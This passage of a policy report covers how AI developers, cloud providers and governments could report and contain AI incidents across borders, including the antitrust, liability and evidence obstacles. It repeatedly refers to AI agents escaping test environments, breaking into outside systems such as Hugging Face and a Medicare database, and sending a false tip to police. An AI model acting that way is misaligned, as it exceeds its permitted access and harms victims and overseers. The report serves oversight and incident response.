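### The instruments side by side

The table includes three cybersecurity rules that were not written for AI but could apply to cloud providers or chip firms. A dash means that the instrument, as published or reported, has no such duty or request.

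| Instrument | Force | Trigger | Tell a government | Tell victims | Tell other firms | Contain or practise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Voluntary | None specific to incidents | Sensitive details to home governments, as appropriate | — | Work toward information sharing | Plan measures for dangerous abilities |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Voluntary | None specific to incidents | — | — | Regular meetings on standards | Internal controls and audits |
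| White House task force (October 2026) | Political demand | AI incidents; no public definition | White House, immediately | — | — | — |
| Ten US practices (October 2026) | Voluntary | Control incident; some practices cover near-misses | Yes | Yes | Through publication | Shut down own agents; run drills |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Law; code voluntary | Serious incident | AI Office, and national authorities as appropriate; 2 to 15 days under the code | — | — | Report possible corrective measures |
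| California SB 53 | Law | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days; an appropriate authority, 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | — | — | Large developers publish their response process |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Law | Critical safety incident | State office, 72 hours | — | — | Publish a safety framework |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Law | Similar to the other state laws | State authorities | — | — | Independent audits from 2028 |
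| US CIRCIA rule | Law; rule not yet final | Substantial cyber incident at a critical infrastructure operator | CISA, 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments | — | — | — |
| EU NIS2 directive | Law | Significant incident at a cloud provider or other covered firm | National response team or authority, 24 hours for a first warning | Users of the service, where appropriate | — | Have incident-handling procedures |
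| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Law | Exploited flaw or severe security incident affecting a digital product | National response team and the EU's cyber agency, 24 hours for a first warning | Affected users of the product | — | Fix flaws in own products |

### GovAI's critique

GovAI argues that current laws do not reliably lead firms to report incidents, let outsiders investigate them, or share the lessons. Its main evidence is that the public learned about the incidents of 2026 from independent researchers, from AI firms and the companies their agents had breached, and from government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. Even where a rule led to a report, as in the EU, it did not require an independent investigation or oblige OpenAI to share what it learned with other developers.

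Zaheed Kara's brief recommends seven changes. Two would widen what firms must report to include near-misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Under those rules, OpenAI would have had reason to report the trouble inside its own systems on 5 July, six days before its agents entered Hugging Face. A regulator who read the report might have asked whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before, and would then have learned about the message board.

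Wider reporting could also overwhelm the people who read the reports. According to Johnson, many of the firms' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer. An office that received reports of them all would need a quick way to pick out the few that required action, and the agencies have not yet agreed on a severity score. Firms may also look less hard for problems if they have to report them. To counter this, GovAI proposes piloting safe harbour arrangements, which would give firms some legal protection if they reported early and candidly.

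Safe harbours would matter because a firm that reports a break-in may be creating evidence against itself. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate among lawmakers and lawyers over whether to hold developers liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main US law against hacking), through the Federal Trade Commission, or under a new federal law. Existing law may not settle the question, and until it does, a cautious lawyer has a reason to delay the report. But a generous safe harbour could leave victims without compensation, so it would have to separate protection for reporting a break-in from protection against liability for the harm.

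GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses, rules on what data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something. Better attribution would have helped Hugging Face most. Finally, GovAI recommends requiring developers to plan how to fix a failure, having someone check that they do it, and sharing the lessons with the rest of the industry.

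That last step would require firms to inform one another, which none of the AI laws now does. But it would come after an investigation, so it would help prevent the next emergency more than stop the current one. None of the seven recommendations would create a duty to warn victims or foreign authorities during an incident.

### Victims

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the American practices leave victims dangerously exposed. However, practice 8 is about affected parties, and the agencies ask developers to open a channel for them. As written, the practices give victims more attention than any of the AI laws do.

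But the practices guide developers, not victims. A victim can use the developer's reporting channel only if it knows that it has been attacked and by whose agent. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police knew neither, and Hugging Face knew only that somebody had broken in. A small hospital in the same position would have no guidance on which records to save or whether to expect the agent to return. And because the practices are voluntary, a developer that decided not to call the hospital would not be breaking a rule.

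Ordinary data-breach laws generally require the organisation that held the data to warn the people affected. When an AI agent breaks into a system and takes data, that organisation is the victim, and the agent's developer may have no such duty. It would be simple to add one. A law could require a developer whose agent enters an outside system without permission to notify the system's owner within a day of finding out, send the relevant logs, and correct any mistakes in the first notice.

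California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers. A victim who suspected that an AI agent was responsible could therefore alert the state without waiting for the developer, but only if the event met the law's high threshold for a critical safety incident.

### Cloud providers and chip firms

The laws written for advanced AI apply to firms that develop models. They cover Google, Amazon and Microsoft as developers, but not a company that only rents out computers. If a stolen model ran on such a company's machines, the AI laws of California, New York and the EU would require a report from the model's developer but not from the company that could disconnect the model.

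The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires cloud providers to send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. But this duty concerns incidents that compromise the provider's own services or data. A runaway AI agent on a properly rented machine would probably not trigger it while the provider's service was working normally, even if the agent were attacking hospitals elsewhere.

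The equivalent US rule is not yet final. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, and CISA expected to finish the detailed rule by September 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA missed that date, and Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported on 10 November that the rule was awaiting White House review.

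The act specifically mentions disruption caused by the compromise of a cloud provider, so an operator that lost service this way would have to report it. As with data-breach laws, the organisation that suffered the incident would make the report. If an AI agent broke into a power company, the power company would have 72 hours to tell CISA, but the agent's developer might not have to report anything.

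Voluntary guidance for cloud firms goes somewhat further. *Communicating Under Pressure*, joint guidance for service providers described by ClearanceJobs, advises them to say what they know, what they don't know and what they are still investigating after an outage, and to update this often. The advice would also suit an AI emergency in which a provider had to disconnect thousands of customers, because each customer would want to know whether the fault was their own.

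Chip firms have the fewest obligations. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products, which can include processors and their firmware, to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. That would matter if an AI agent spread through a flaw in a chip's firmware, but it would not require Nvidia to help find the chips running a dangerous model. Nvidia signed the White House accord, but its four points concern companies that train and deploy models, so they apply to Nvidia's own models and not to the processors it sells.

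Several large cloud and chip firms have also signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter calling for a global surge in cyber defence. The signatories include Amazon's cloud arm, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, AMD, Arm, Broadcom and Micron, as well as Anthropic and Hugging Face, but not Nvidia. The letter shows that many of the relevant firms will publicly support a common cause, but it does not oblige them to respond when called on in an emergency.

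### One firm, one government

Every binding AI law in the table requires individual developers to report to a public authority. None requires a developer to warn a rival whose model may have the same fault, or to help another firm contain an incident. Each report generally serves one country, though the EU is a partial exception because its AI Office works for 27. The EU goes further for cybersecurity incidents. Under NIS2, when an incident affects several member states, the national response team that receives the report must, where appropriate, inform the other affected states and the EU's cyber agency. This rule for passing warnings across borders applies only within the EU.

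Suppose an American developer's AI agent disables a hospital network in Brazil and patients die. The developer would have to report the incident to California and, from January, to New York. The laws in the table would not clearly require it to tell anyone in Brazil. California's 24-hour rule comes closest. If more lives are at imminent risk, the developer must choose an authority suited to the incident and notify it within 24 hours, but the law was not designed for notifying foreign governments. Brazil would depend on the developer volunteering the information or on the US government passing it on, and federal officials might be waiting for California to send them the report.

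*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* similarly argues that differences between jurisdictions' reporting and escalation rules affect who learns of a risk and when. These differences also create work for the firm, whose lawyers would have to apply several definitions and deadlines to the same facts during the worst days of an incident. That would take time from people who could be calling the victims.

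Governments could impose broader duties. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, from 2025, would require each developer to explain, before deployment, why its system does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened that argument would count as an incident, even if it hurt no one. After the initial notice and any emergency containment, the responsible agency could demand the information it needed to investigate, and then order all relevant AI providers to strengthen their security. An incident at one firm would then lead to action at the others without relying on firms to share information voluntarily. But the agency's orders would not bind providers in other countries, so those with the same weakness would have to learn about it some other way.

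## Will rival firms share bad news and act together?

No AI law yet requires a developer to warn a rival or help it contain an incident, so both are voluntary. Firms have reason to hesitate, since preparing for an emergency costs money and mostly benefits others. Competition law limits what rivals may agree on, and a frank account of a failure can be used against the firm in court. The firm with the best evidence may also be the one whose AI agent caused the damage.

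### Who pays for being ready

Isaak Mengesha argues in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* that firms will spend too little on preparing for emergencies because each firm must pay for its own preparations, such as a response team that is idle for most of the year, while the benefits are spread among everyone who might have been harmed. Firms also gain from being vague about their plans, since a developer that has never said when it would shut down a model has more freedom to bargain with regulators and competitors.

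In this invented example, five developers can each spend $10 million a year on a response team. Each team cuts every developer's expected losses by $4 million a year and the public's by $20 million. A developer that sets up the only team spends $10 million and saves $4 million, so it loses $6 million. If all five set up teams, each saves $20 million and comes out $10 million ahead. But a developer that drops out while the other four continue still saves $16 million and pays nothing. Each developer therefore does best by leaving the teams to the others. If they all do that, there are no teams, although five would have cost $50 million a year and saved developers and the public a total of $200 million.

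Mengesha proposes that firms exchange "if this, then that" response plans before anything goes wrong. A public authority would keep a library of emergency scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan describing what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to look for gaps. It might find, for example, that three cloud providers were each waiting for a developer to confirm a theft before suspending any accounts, while the developer was waiting for evidence from them.

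Exchanging plans helps most when a response works only if everyone takes part. Suppose a stolen model has to be removed from five clouds, and missing one makes the rest of the work useless. Being ready costs each provider $10 million and is worth $20 million to it, but only if the other four are ready too. A provider should then prepare only if it thinks the chance that all four will be ready is above 50%. If each seems 80% likely to be ready, that chance is 0.8⁴, or 41%, and the provider does nothing. If credible plans raise each figure to 90%, the chance becomes 66% and preparing is worthwhile. Mengesha cites similar evidence from experiments on climate cooperation. Players who did not know where the threshold for catastrophe lay stopped contributing, even though they wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes.

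Plans alone would not solve the first example, in which dropping out saves a developer $6 million whatever the others do. Mengesha suggests adding rewards, such as lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and bonds that a firm forfeits if it fails to act as promised. If a firm without a team would lose its bond only in an emergency, and the chance of one is 10% a year, the bond would have to exceed $60 million to outweigh the $6 million saving.

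He acknowledges that firms might file impressive plans they could not carry out, and that these plans could make everyone overconfident. Regular exercises would expose some of the unworkable plans. He also thinks a registry could start small, with a set of scenarios, a few willing firms, someone to review the plans and some tabletop exercises.

Firms have one selfish reason to help each other: a disaster at one company can bring regulation and public anger down on all of them. American nuclear utilities understood this after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and within nine months they had founded an institute that inspects members' plants and circulates the lessons of their mistakes. But most of those utilities had local monopolies and did not compete for customers, whereas AI developers compete hard. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition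 and the profit motive among the main obstacles to coordination.

### Warning a rival is safer than agreeing with one

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a court could treat a joint pause in AI development as an agreement to limit output.

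Suppose two developers' coding agents have the same dangerous flaw. If one developer sends the other a technical description, each can still decide for itself what to do. But if they agree to suspend both agents until both have a fix, their customers lose a service and cannot switch to the rival. An agreement to pause training would also delay competing future products. Cloud providers that agree to refuse service to a particular customer face a related antitrust risk, because a court might treat the agreement as a group boycott.

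Good intentions may not protect rival firms from antitrust law if they act together. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

A pause is also more likely to hold if the firms specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. But as the Lawfare analysis points out, those details make the pause look more like an agreement among competitors about when to release products. Mengesha's response plans carry some of the same risk, because a plan could reveal when a developer would withdraw a product. Filing the plans with a public authority that restricts access to them, as he proposes, would be safer than sending them directly to rivals.

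#### The subscribers' lawsuit

A lawsuit in September 2026 claimed that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had violated antitrust laws. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult, and asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI publicly supported the essay the same day. However, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that his company would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust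 laws* (2026).

Six days after the essay, four paying AI subscribers sued all four companies in federal court in California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). The plaintiffs argue that a subscription buys future improvements as well as today's model, so customers get less for the same price if the companies agree to improve their models more slowly (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

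The complaint has weaknesses. The four plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement has not yet affected any product, and several executives praising an essay may not amount to an agreement. The case is also at an early stage. When Levine last updated his account, on 3 October, the companies had until mid-October to respond and the first case conference was due on 23 December. At that point, no court had allowed the plaintiffs to represent other subscribers. As of early December, there is no public sign of a ruling.

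The lawsuit could discourage cooperation even if it fails. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint cites Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. A cautious lawyer could conclude that executives should say as little as possible about working with rivals. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter clearly beneficial cooperation.

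#### Exemption or guidance

The companies are unlikely to get an antitrust waiver soon. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted their sincerity in asking for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). As Law360 described it, that request was for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which is far more than a waiver for certain conversations. Industry critics Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they also propose a way to structure safety talks.

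Antitrust experts have been less worried about the problem. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of them whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI needed special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help, though it gives no count. One panelist pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives, and preferred direct regulation of AI. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

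The panel answered a question about slowing AI down, so its views apply only indirectly to emergencies. But ordinary law can probably handle a message about a stolen password if it can handle a debate about the pace of a whole industry.

Several panellists recommended business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells firms whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. One added that the replies would need to be prompt. Developers could submit an emergency protocol now and have an answer before they needed it. Such a letter would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit, because it does not bind private plaintiffs, and only Congress could protect firms from such suits.

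#### The 2014 precedent

Computer security firms faced the same worry about competition law a decade ago. In April 2014 the Department of Justice and the FTC said in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. They reasoned that such information is usually very technical, like the signature of a malicious program or the address an attack comes from, and reveals little about prices, output or business plans. They would judge such sharing under the rule of reason. The 2015 information-sharing law added an antitrust exemption, which is currently temporary.

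The statement does not have the force of law, but the agencies kept it when they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and there is no public sign that they have withdrawn it since. In February 2026 they asked for comments on replacement guidelines, which they were still preparing in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged the agencies to include clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Another Lawfare article proposes that the agencies issue guidance promising to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

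The 2014 reasoning would cover much of what firms need to share in an AI emergency. The storage account and server address that linked OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face are the kind of technical detail the agencies had in mind. Sharing an unreleased model's abilities or training schedule would be harder to justify, because competitors could use that information to plan their own products, but a developer could usually leave it out of a first warning.

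Shutting down services together is legally riskier than exchanging warnings, but firms may not need an agreement to do it. Each could receive the same facts and make its own decision, which is normally lawful even if they all decide the same thing. If that were too unreliable, a government with the legal power could order them all to suspend the service, which would make it much harder to accuse them of a private deal. American guidance or an American order would still not settle the matter under European competition law, which applies to most of the same firms.

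### Frank reports can become evidence

Hoefer says that candid incident reports can be used against the companies that write them. A good report records what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Those details could help other developers prevent the next incident, but they could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what the company knew and when.

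Hiring an outside investigator through a law firm does not reliably keep the findings secret. In 2020 a US court ordered Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach to customers who were suing the bank, even though the bank's lawyers had directed the work. The court thought the bank would have commissioned much the same report anyway. Companies that fear such rulings may ask their investigators to write less down.

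Aviation has dealt with this problem for 50 years. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew in the United States can report mistakes and near-misses to NASA, the space agency, which removes names and other identifying details before it shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, ran the first version in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which had no such power, took over in 1976.

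The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who send them. A pilot who reports within ten days can also usually avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of the mistake another way, as long as the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot has a clean recent record. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. The FAA can still record that the pilot broke a rule.

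Under a separate programme, an airline can generally avoid a civil penalty if it discloses its own violation before the FAA finds out, stops the violation at once and carries out an approved fix.

Accidents fall under another set of rules. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates them and publishes its view of the cause. US law bars people from using the Board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but they can use the facts its investigators collected. Families of people killed in a crash can still sue the airline and win.

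A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's early report and its analysis of the cause, while leaving the developer liable for the damage. This would address the concern that a generous safe harbour might leave victims without compensation. The rule should exclude deliberate concealment, and probably also repeated failures to act on earlier warnings. For example, OpenAI's staff had seen agents taking control of an internal service in early July, so another escape was unlikely to be a complete surprise.

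Aviation is an imperfect model for AI, partly because the few leading developers could not stay anonymous as easily as pilots can. American legal protection for reports also would not bind foreign courts. If a developer told the US government that its AI agent had hacked an Australian hospital, US law could stop American plaintiffs from using the report, but an Australian court would apply its own rules of evidence.

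Firms also keep secrets for reasons other than lawsuits, such as to protect customers' conversations or to hide a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. An urgent warning can leave out most of this information. The victim of a break-in first needs to know when it happened, which accounts and addresses the AI agent used, and whom to call. The developer can send the analysis of the cause weeks later, under whatever protection the law provides.

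### When the firm that caused the incident holds the evidence

A company investigating its own AI agent decides which logs to examine, whom to hire and when to publish. It can mislead people without lying, for example by describing a confirmed break-in and leaving out two suspected ones. But nobody can simply exclude the company, because its engineers may be the only people who understand the records.

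The NTSB handles the same difficulty by inviting the aircraft's manufacturer and the airline to supply technical experts, who work under the Board's direction. The companies may not send lawyers or insurers, and the Board alone writes the conclusions. The independent investigations that GovAI recommends for serious AI incidents could work the same way.

A case from computer security shows why outside investigators are useful. In 2022 the US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled loosely on the NTSB but without the power to compel evidence. When the board studied a Chinese hack of Microsoft's email service, it found that Microsoft had published a likely cause in September 2023 and later realised it had no evidence for part of the explanation. Microsoft corrected its public account only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. The board's report was severe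 even though Microsoft had cooperated voluntarily. But the Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, so a board for AI would need a firmer legal basis.

#### Assessors inside the firm

Investigators usually arrive after an incident, when they can do little to stop it. Amodei's essay proposes placing independent assessors permanently inside each leading developer, with access like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this and announced in October that six staff of METR, the research group that had examined the Hugging Face breach, would have such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups, each setting the scope of the group's work. OpenAI can remove confidential information from the groups' reports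 and ask them to delay publication.

Assessors who already know a company's systems could save hours in an emergency. They could also tell a government or a victim whether the company's account matched its logs. Other firms would be more willing to act on an account that had been checked this way.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is true of the present arrangement, since a developer chooses to let the evaluators in and could presumably end the agreement. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, which would partly answer the objection. For emergencies, a law should also specify whom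 the evaluators may call and state that they don't need the company's permission. They should be able to warn a hospital, for example, without delay, even if it might be reasonable to make them wait before publishing.

#### Keeping the records

Assessors and investigators can do little if the logs are gone, and the October 2026 practices for developers, which include keeping tamper-resistant logs, are voluntary.

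A common way to make a log tamper-resistant is to store with each entry a hash of that entry and the previous hash. Changing an old entry then changes every hash that follows. If the company regularly sends its latest hash to an outsider, it cannot rewrite the history undetected, and the outsider learns nothing about the contents. The method shows whether someone has altered a record, but not whether the system recorded everything.

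A duty to preserve records also has to start before anyone knows an incident has happened. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and OpenAI may have taken 54 days to find the Medicare breach. Deleting logs after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence in both cases. Keeping them for 90 days would have preserved it, but longer would be safer, since there may be incidents that firms still haven't noticed. Storing records of billions of runs is expensive, and customers may object to developers keeping their conversations for longer. A rule could start with internal tests and research agents, which caused all three of the 2026 incidents and involve fewer customers' data.

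#### Penalties for hiding an incident

Executives can already face prosecution for concealment in some circumstances. In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay them $100,000 and have them sign nondisclosure agreements while the FTC was investigating the company over an earlier breach. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing that investigation and concealing a crime, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation. The case depended on the hackers having committed a crime and on an investigation already being open. If a developer stayed silent about an accident caused by its own AI agent, there might be no crime to conceal and no open investigation to obstruct.

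The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose, in another invented example, that reporting an incident would cost a company $10 million. If the company hides the incident, it has a 25% chance of being discovered and having to pay the $10 million plus a penalty of *P*. Hiding then costs 0.25 × ($10 million + *P*) on average, so reporting is cheaper only if *P* is more than $30 million. With a penalty of $1 million, the most that California's law allows for one violation, reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery were above about 91%. Higher penalties would therefore encourage reporting, as would anything that made discovery more likely, such as preserved logs, embedded assessors and protection for employees who speak up.

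### The obstacles that law can remove

The legal obstacles are the easiest to deal with. Congress could permanently protect urgent warnings from antitrust claims, including warnings to foreign victims and warnings about an AI agent that hasn't bypassed any security measure. It could also bar the use of incident reports in damages suits, require developers to keep their logs, and give an independent board the power to demand those logs. The antitrust authorities could act sooner by confirming that their 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information applies to AI control incidents.

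Law can partly address the funding problem by requiring every large developer to have a response team, so that none gains by leaving the work to the others. Inspectors would find it harder to tell whether a team was any good than whether it existed, and a company under commercial pressure might staff it with whoever was available.

Sharing bad news will still carry commercial risks, whatever the law says about liability. If a developer warns that an unreleased model has escaped, competitors learn that the model exists and get a hint of what it can do. Customers may also leave or investors may sell, and no safe harbour can stop them. Developers could reduce these risks by giving sensitive details to an independent assessor and sending rivals only what they need to protect themselves, but the rivals would still learn something.

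A law also cannot make people recognise an emergency. When OpenAI's on-call staff let the agents' test continue on 27 June, they were not worried about antitrust law or the consequences of reporting, because they did not think there was anything to report. Better monitoring and regular exercises would have been more likely to change that decision than any of the legal protections.

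## How could firms and states share the work across borders?

When a developer's staff recognise an emergency and the company's lawyers let them discuss it, they need to know whether to call another firm or their own government, and whoever answers needs the power to act. States could coordinate with each other and instruct their own firms, firms could coordinate with each other and keep states informed, or the companies that operate the computers that AI runs on could act in a joint network under authority from states. Nobody has yet built any of these arrangements for AI, but governments, researchers and companies have proposed parts of all three.

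### States instruct their own firms

China comes closest to a state-run system for AI emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes guidelines issued in September 2025 by TC260, a national standards committee for information security. The guidelines sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out what providers should do in each phase of an emergency, from prevention to recovery.

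*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* proposed in 2025 that China connect this system to developers' own safety policies, and Zhang and colleagues develop the idea in more detail. Many AI services must already register with Chinese regulators before release, so regulators could also require developers to submit a safety policy and test for the dangerous abilities it lists before they can register. Officials would then have the firm's plan on file in an emergency.

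The proposal would do more to prevent emergencies than to end them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that safety policies mostly help with the first two phases, prevention and early warning. The response phase needs other measures, such as cloud providers cutting off the computing power that a self-copying model depends on. The three Chinese firms that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 had also not published the frameworks they promised.

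China has already shown how quickly a state can instruct organisations it controls when it doesn't need another country to act. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread rapidly through Chinese companies and local governments. Regulators soon restricted it in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, warned that it might misread an instruction and delete important data. General cybersecurity rules in force since November 2025 also require operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four hours.

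Other governments would need similar powers at home. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 Chatham House report by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, recommends emergency powers that take effect automatically when defined conditions are met. A government could then demand data quickly, temporarily restrict an AI system and open its channels to other countries. Courts and transparency rules would limit these powers. Otherwise, a government could declare an AI emergency to silence an inconvenient service.

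Chatham House wants decision-makers in different countries to have back-channels like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. It considers large international meetings too slow for an emergency, though they can settle common terms and "red lines" beforehand. The incident line that US officials planned before the September summit with China would be such a back-channel.

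A hotline only works if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart. A political quarrel can block a technical message in the same way when both sides need it. Formal legal cooperation is dependable but slow. Members of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, keep contact points open around the clock and can quickly ask each other to preserve data. But a 2014 study by the convention's committee found that replies to formal requests to hand over data usually took between six and 24 months.

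#### A coordinator at the United Nations

Some leaders want an international institution to bring states together. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published on 21 September, asks UN members to explore creating one that could set standards, support verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed it, but those of the United States and China did not. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, went further in October by calling for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems, as Zaidi (2026) reported in *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*.

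Coordination through the UN would include more countries than any alliance, and could make drastic measures easier to accept. Disaster relief offers a useful precedent. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami exposed poor coordination among aid agencies, they agreed on a lead organisation for each type of work, such as health, shelter or telecommunications. Governments and firms could likewise agree in advance who leads on tracing an AI system, warning its targets or restoring services.

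The UN has little power to make states or companies act, though, and Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that it has the speed or technical skill for a crisis. They suggest more modestly that the UN's office for digital technology could write procedures for AI incidents that cross borders, and that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. The institution proposed in the September call would also convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. That could help them prepare, but an emergency may involve a model that crossed the threshold months earlier.

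#### Who could speak for Chinese firms?

A foreign developer that traced its model to a Chinese cloud could contact several organisations. CNCERT is the obvious contact for another country's response team, and it helped write China's main guidance on AI risks. The AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed body, could reach many developers at once. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed its safety commitments in December 2024. The China AI Safety and Development Association convened the session that updated those commitments in July 2025, when five more companies signed. The alliance and the association are both known for commitments and guidance rather than for urgent incident response.

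Chinese companies may not feel free to share information abroad on their own. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a dangerous flaw in Log4j, a free program that much of the world's software uses, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The following month China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly told the ministry too. Chinese rules also forbid people to give details of undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Alibaba's engineers would therefore have good reason to consult the government before answering a call from a company in California.

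A workable compromise might be to make CNCERT the official contact, while Beijing gives cloud providers standing permission to directly exchange the few facts needed to find and stop a model. American developers would need equivalent permission under US export rules.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese firms would be open to this. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), a report led by Chinese and British academics. It recommends specialist contact points in each country, shared criteria for escalating an incident, deadlines for responding and joint exercises. The recommendations do not bind the contributors, but they are close to what Western planners have asked for.

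### Firms act and inform states

Firms already have authority over their own machines and accounts. A cloud provider doesn't need a court's permission to suspend a customer who breaks its terms of service, and it can usually do this in every country where it operates. A response led by firms may therefore be the fastest. The Frontier Model Forum describes incident response in a similar way.

Chatham House wants companies to build emergency channels for monitoring and response into their existing industry associations, forums and conferences. It would include energy, mining and telecoms companies, because a crisis could disrupt their supplies or require their help. Companies should also agree beforehand on the joint actions they would take if an AI system crossed a red line, such as shutting down a model or releasing a patch. Using existing bodies would save time, but plans for joint shutdowns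 would need careful legal advice because of competition law.

This arrangement is weak because it lets the firm responsible for an incident decide what to tell everyone else, and when. At a closed meeting during Singapore's cybersecurity week in October, countries asked Anthropic and OpenAI to report more quickly when AI systems carry out attacks or break-ins, according to Ng (2026), in *Singapore International Cyber Week*. A group of firms also can't compel a provider to help if it refuses.

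### Operators act under authority from states

In a joint network, states would decide in advance what events count as an emergency and which measures operators may take without approval. In an emergency, the developer and cloud providers would contact each other directly and act on their own machines within those limits. Their governments would receive the same messages at the same time. The operators would need approval from a named on-duty official for anything more drastic, such as cutting off a whole region.

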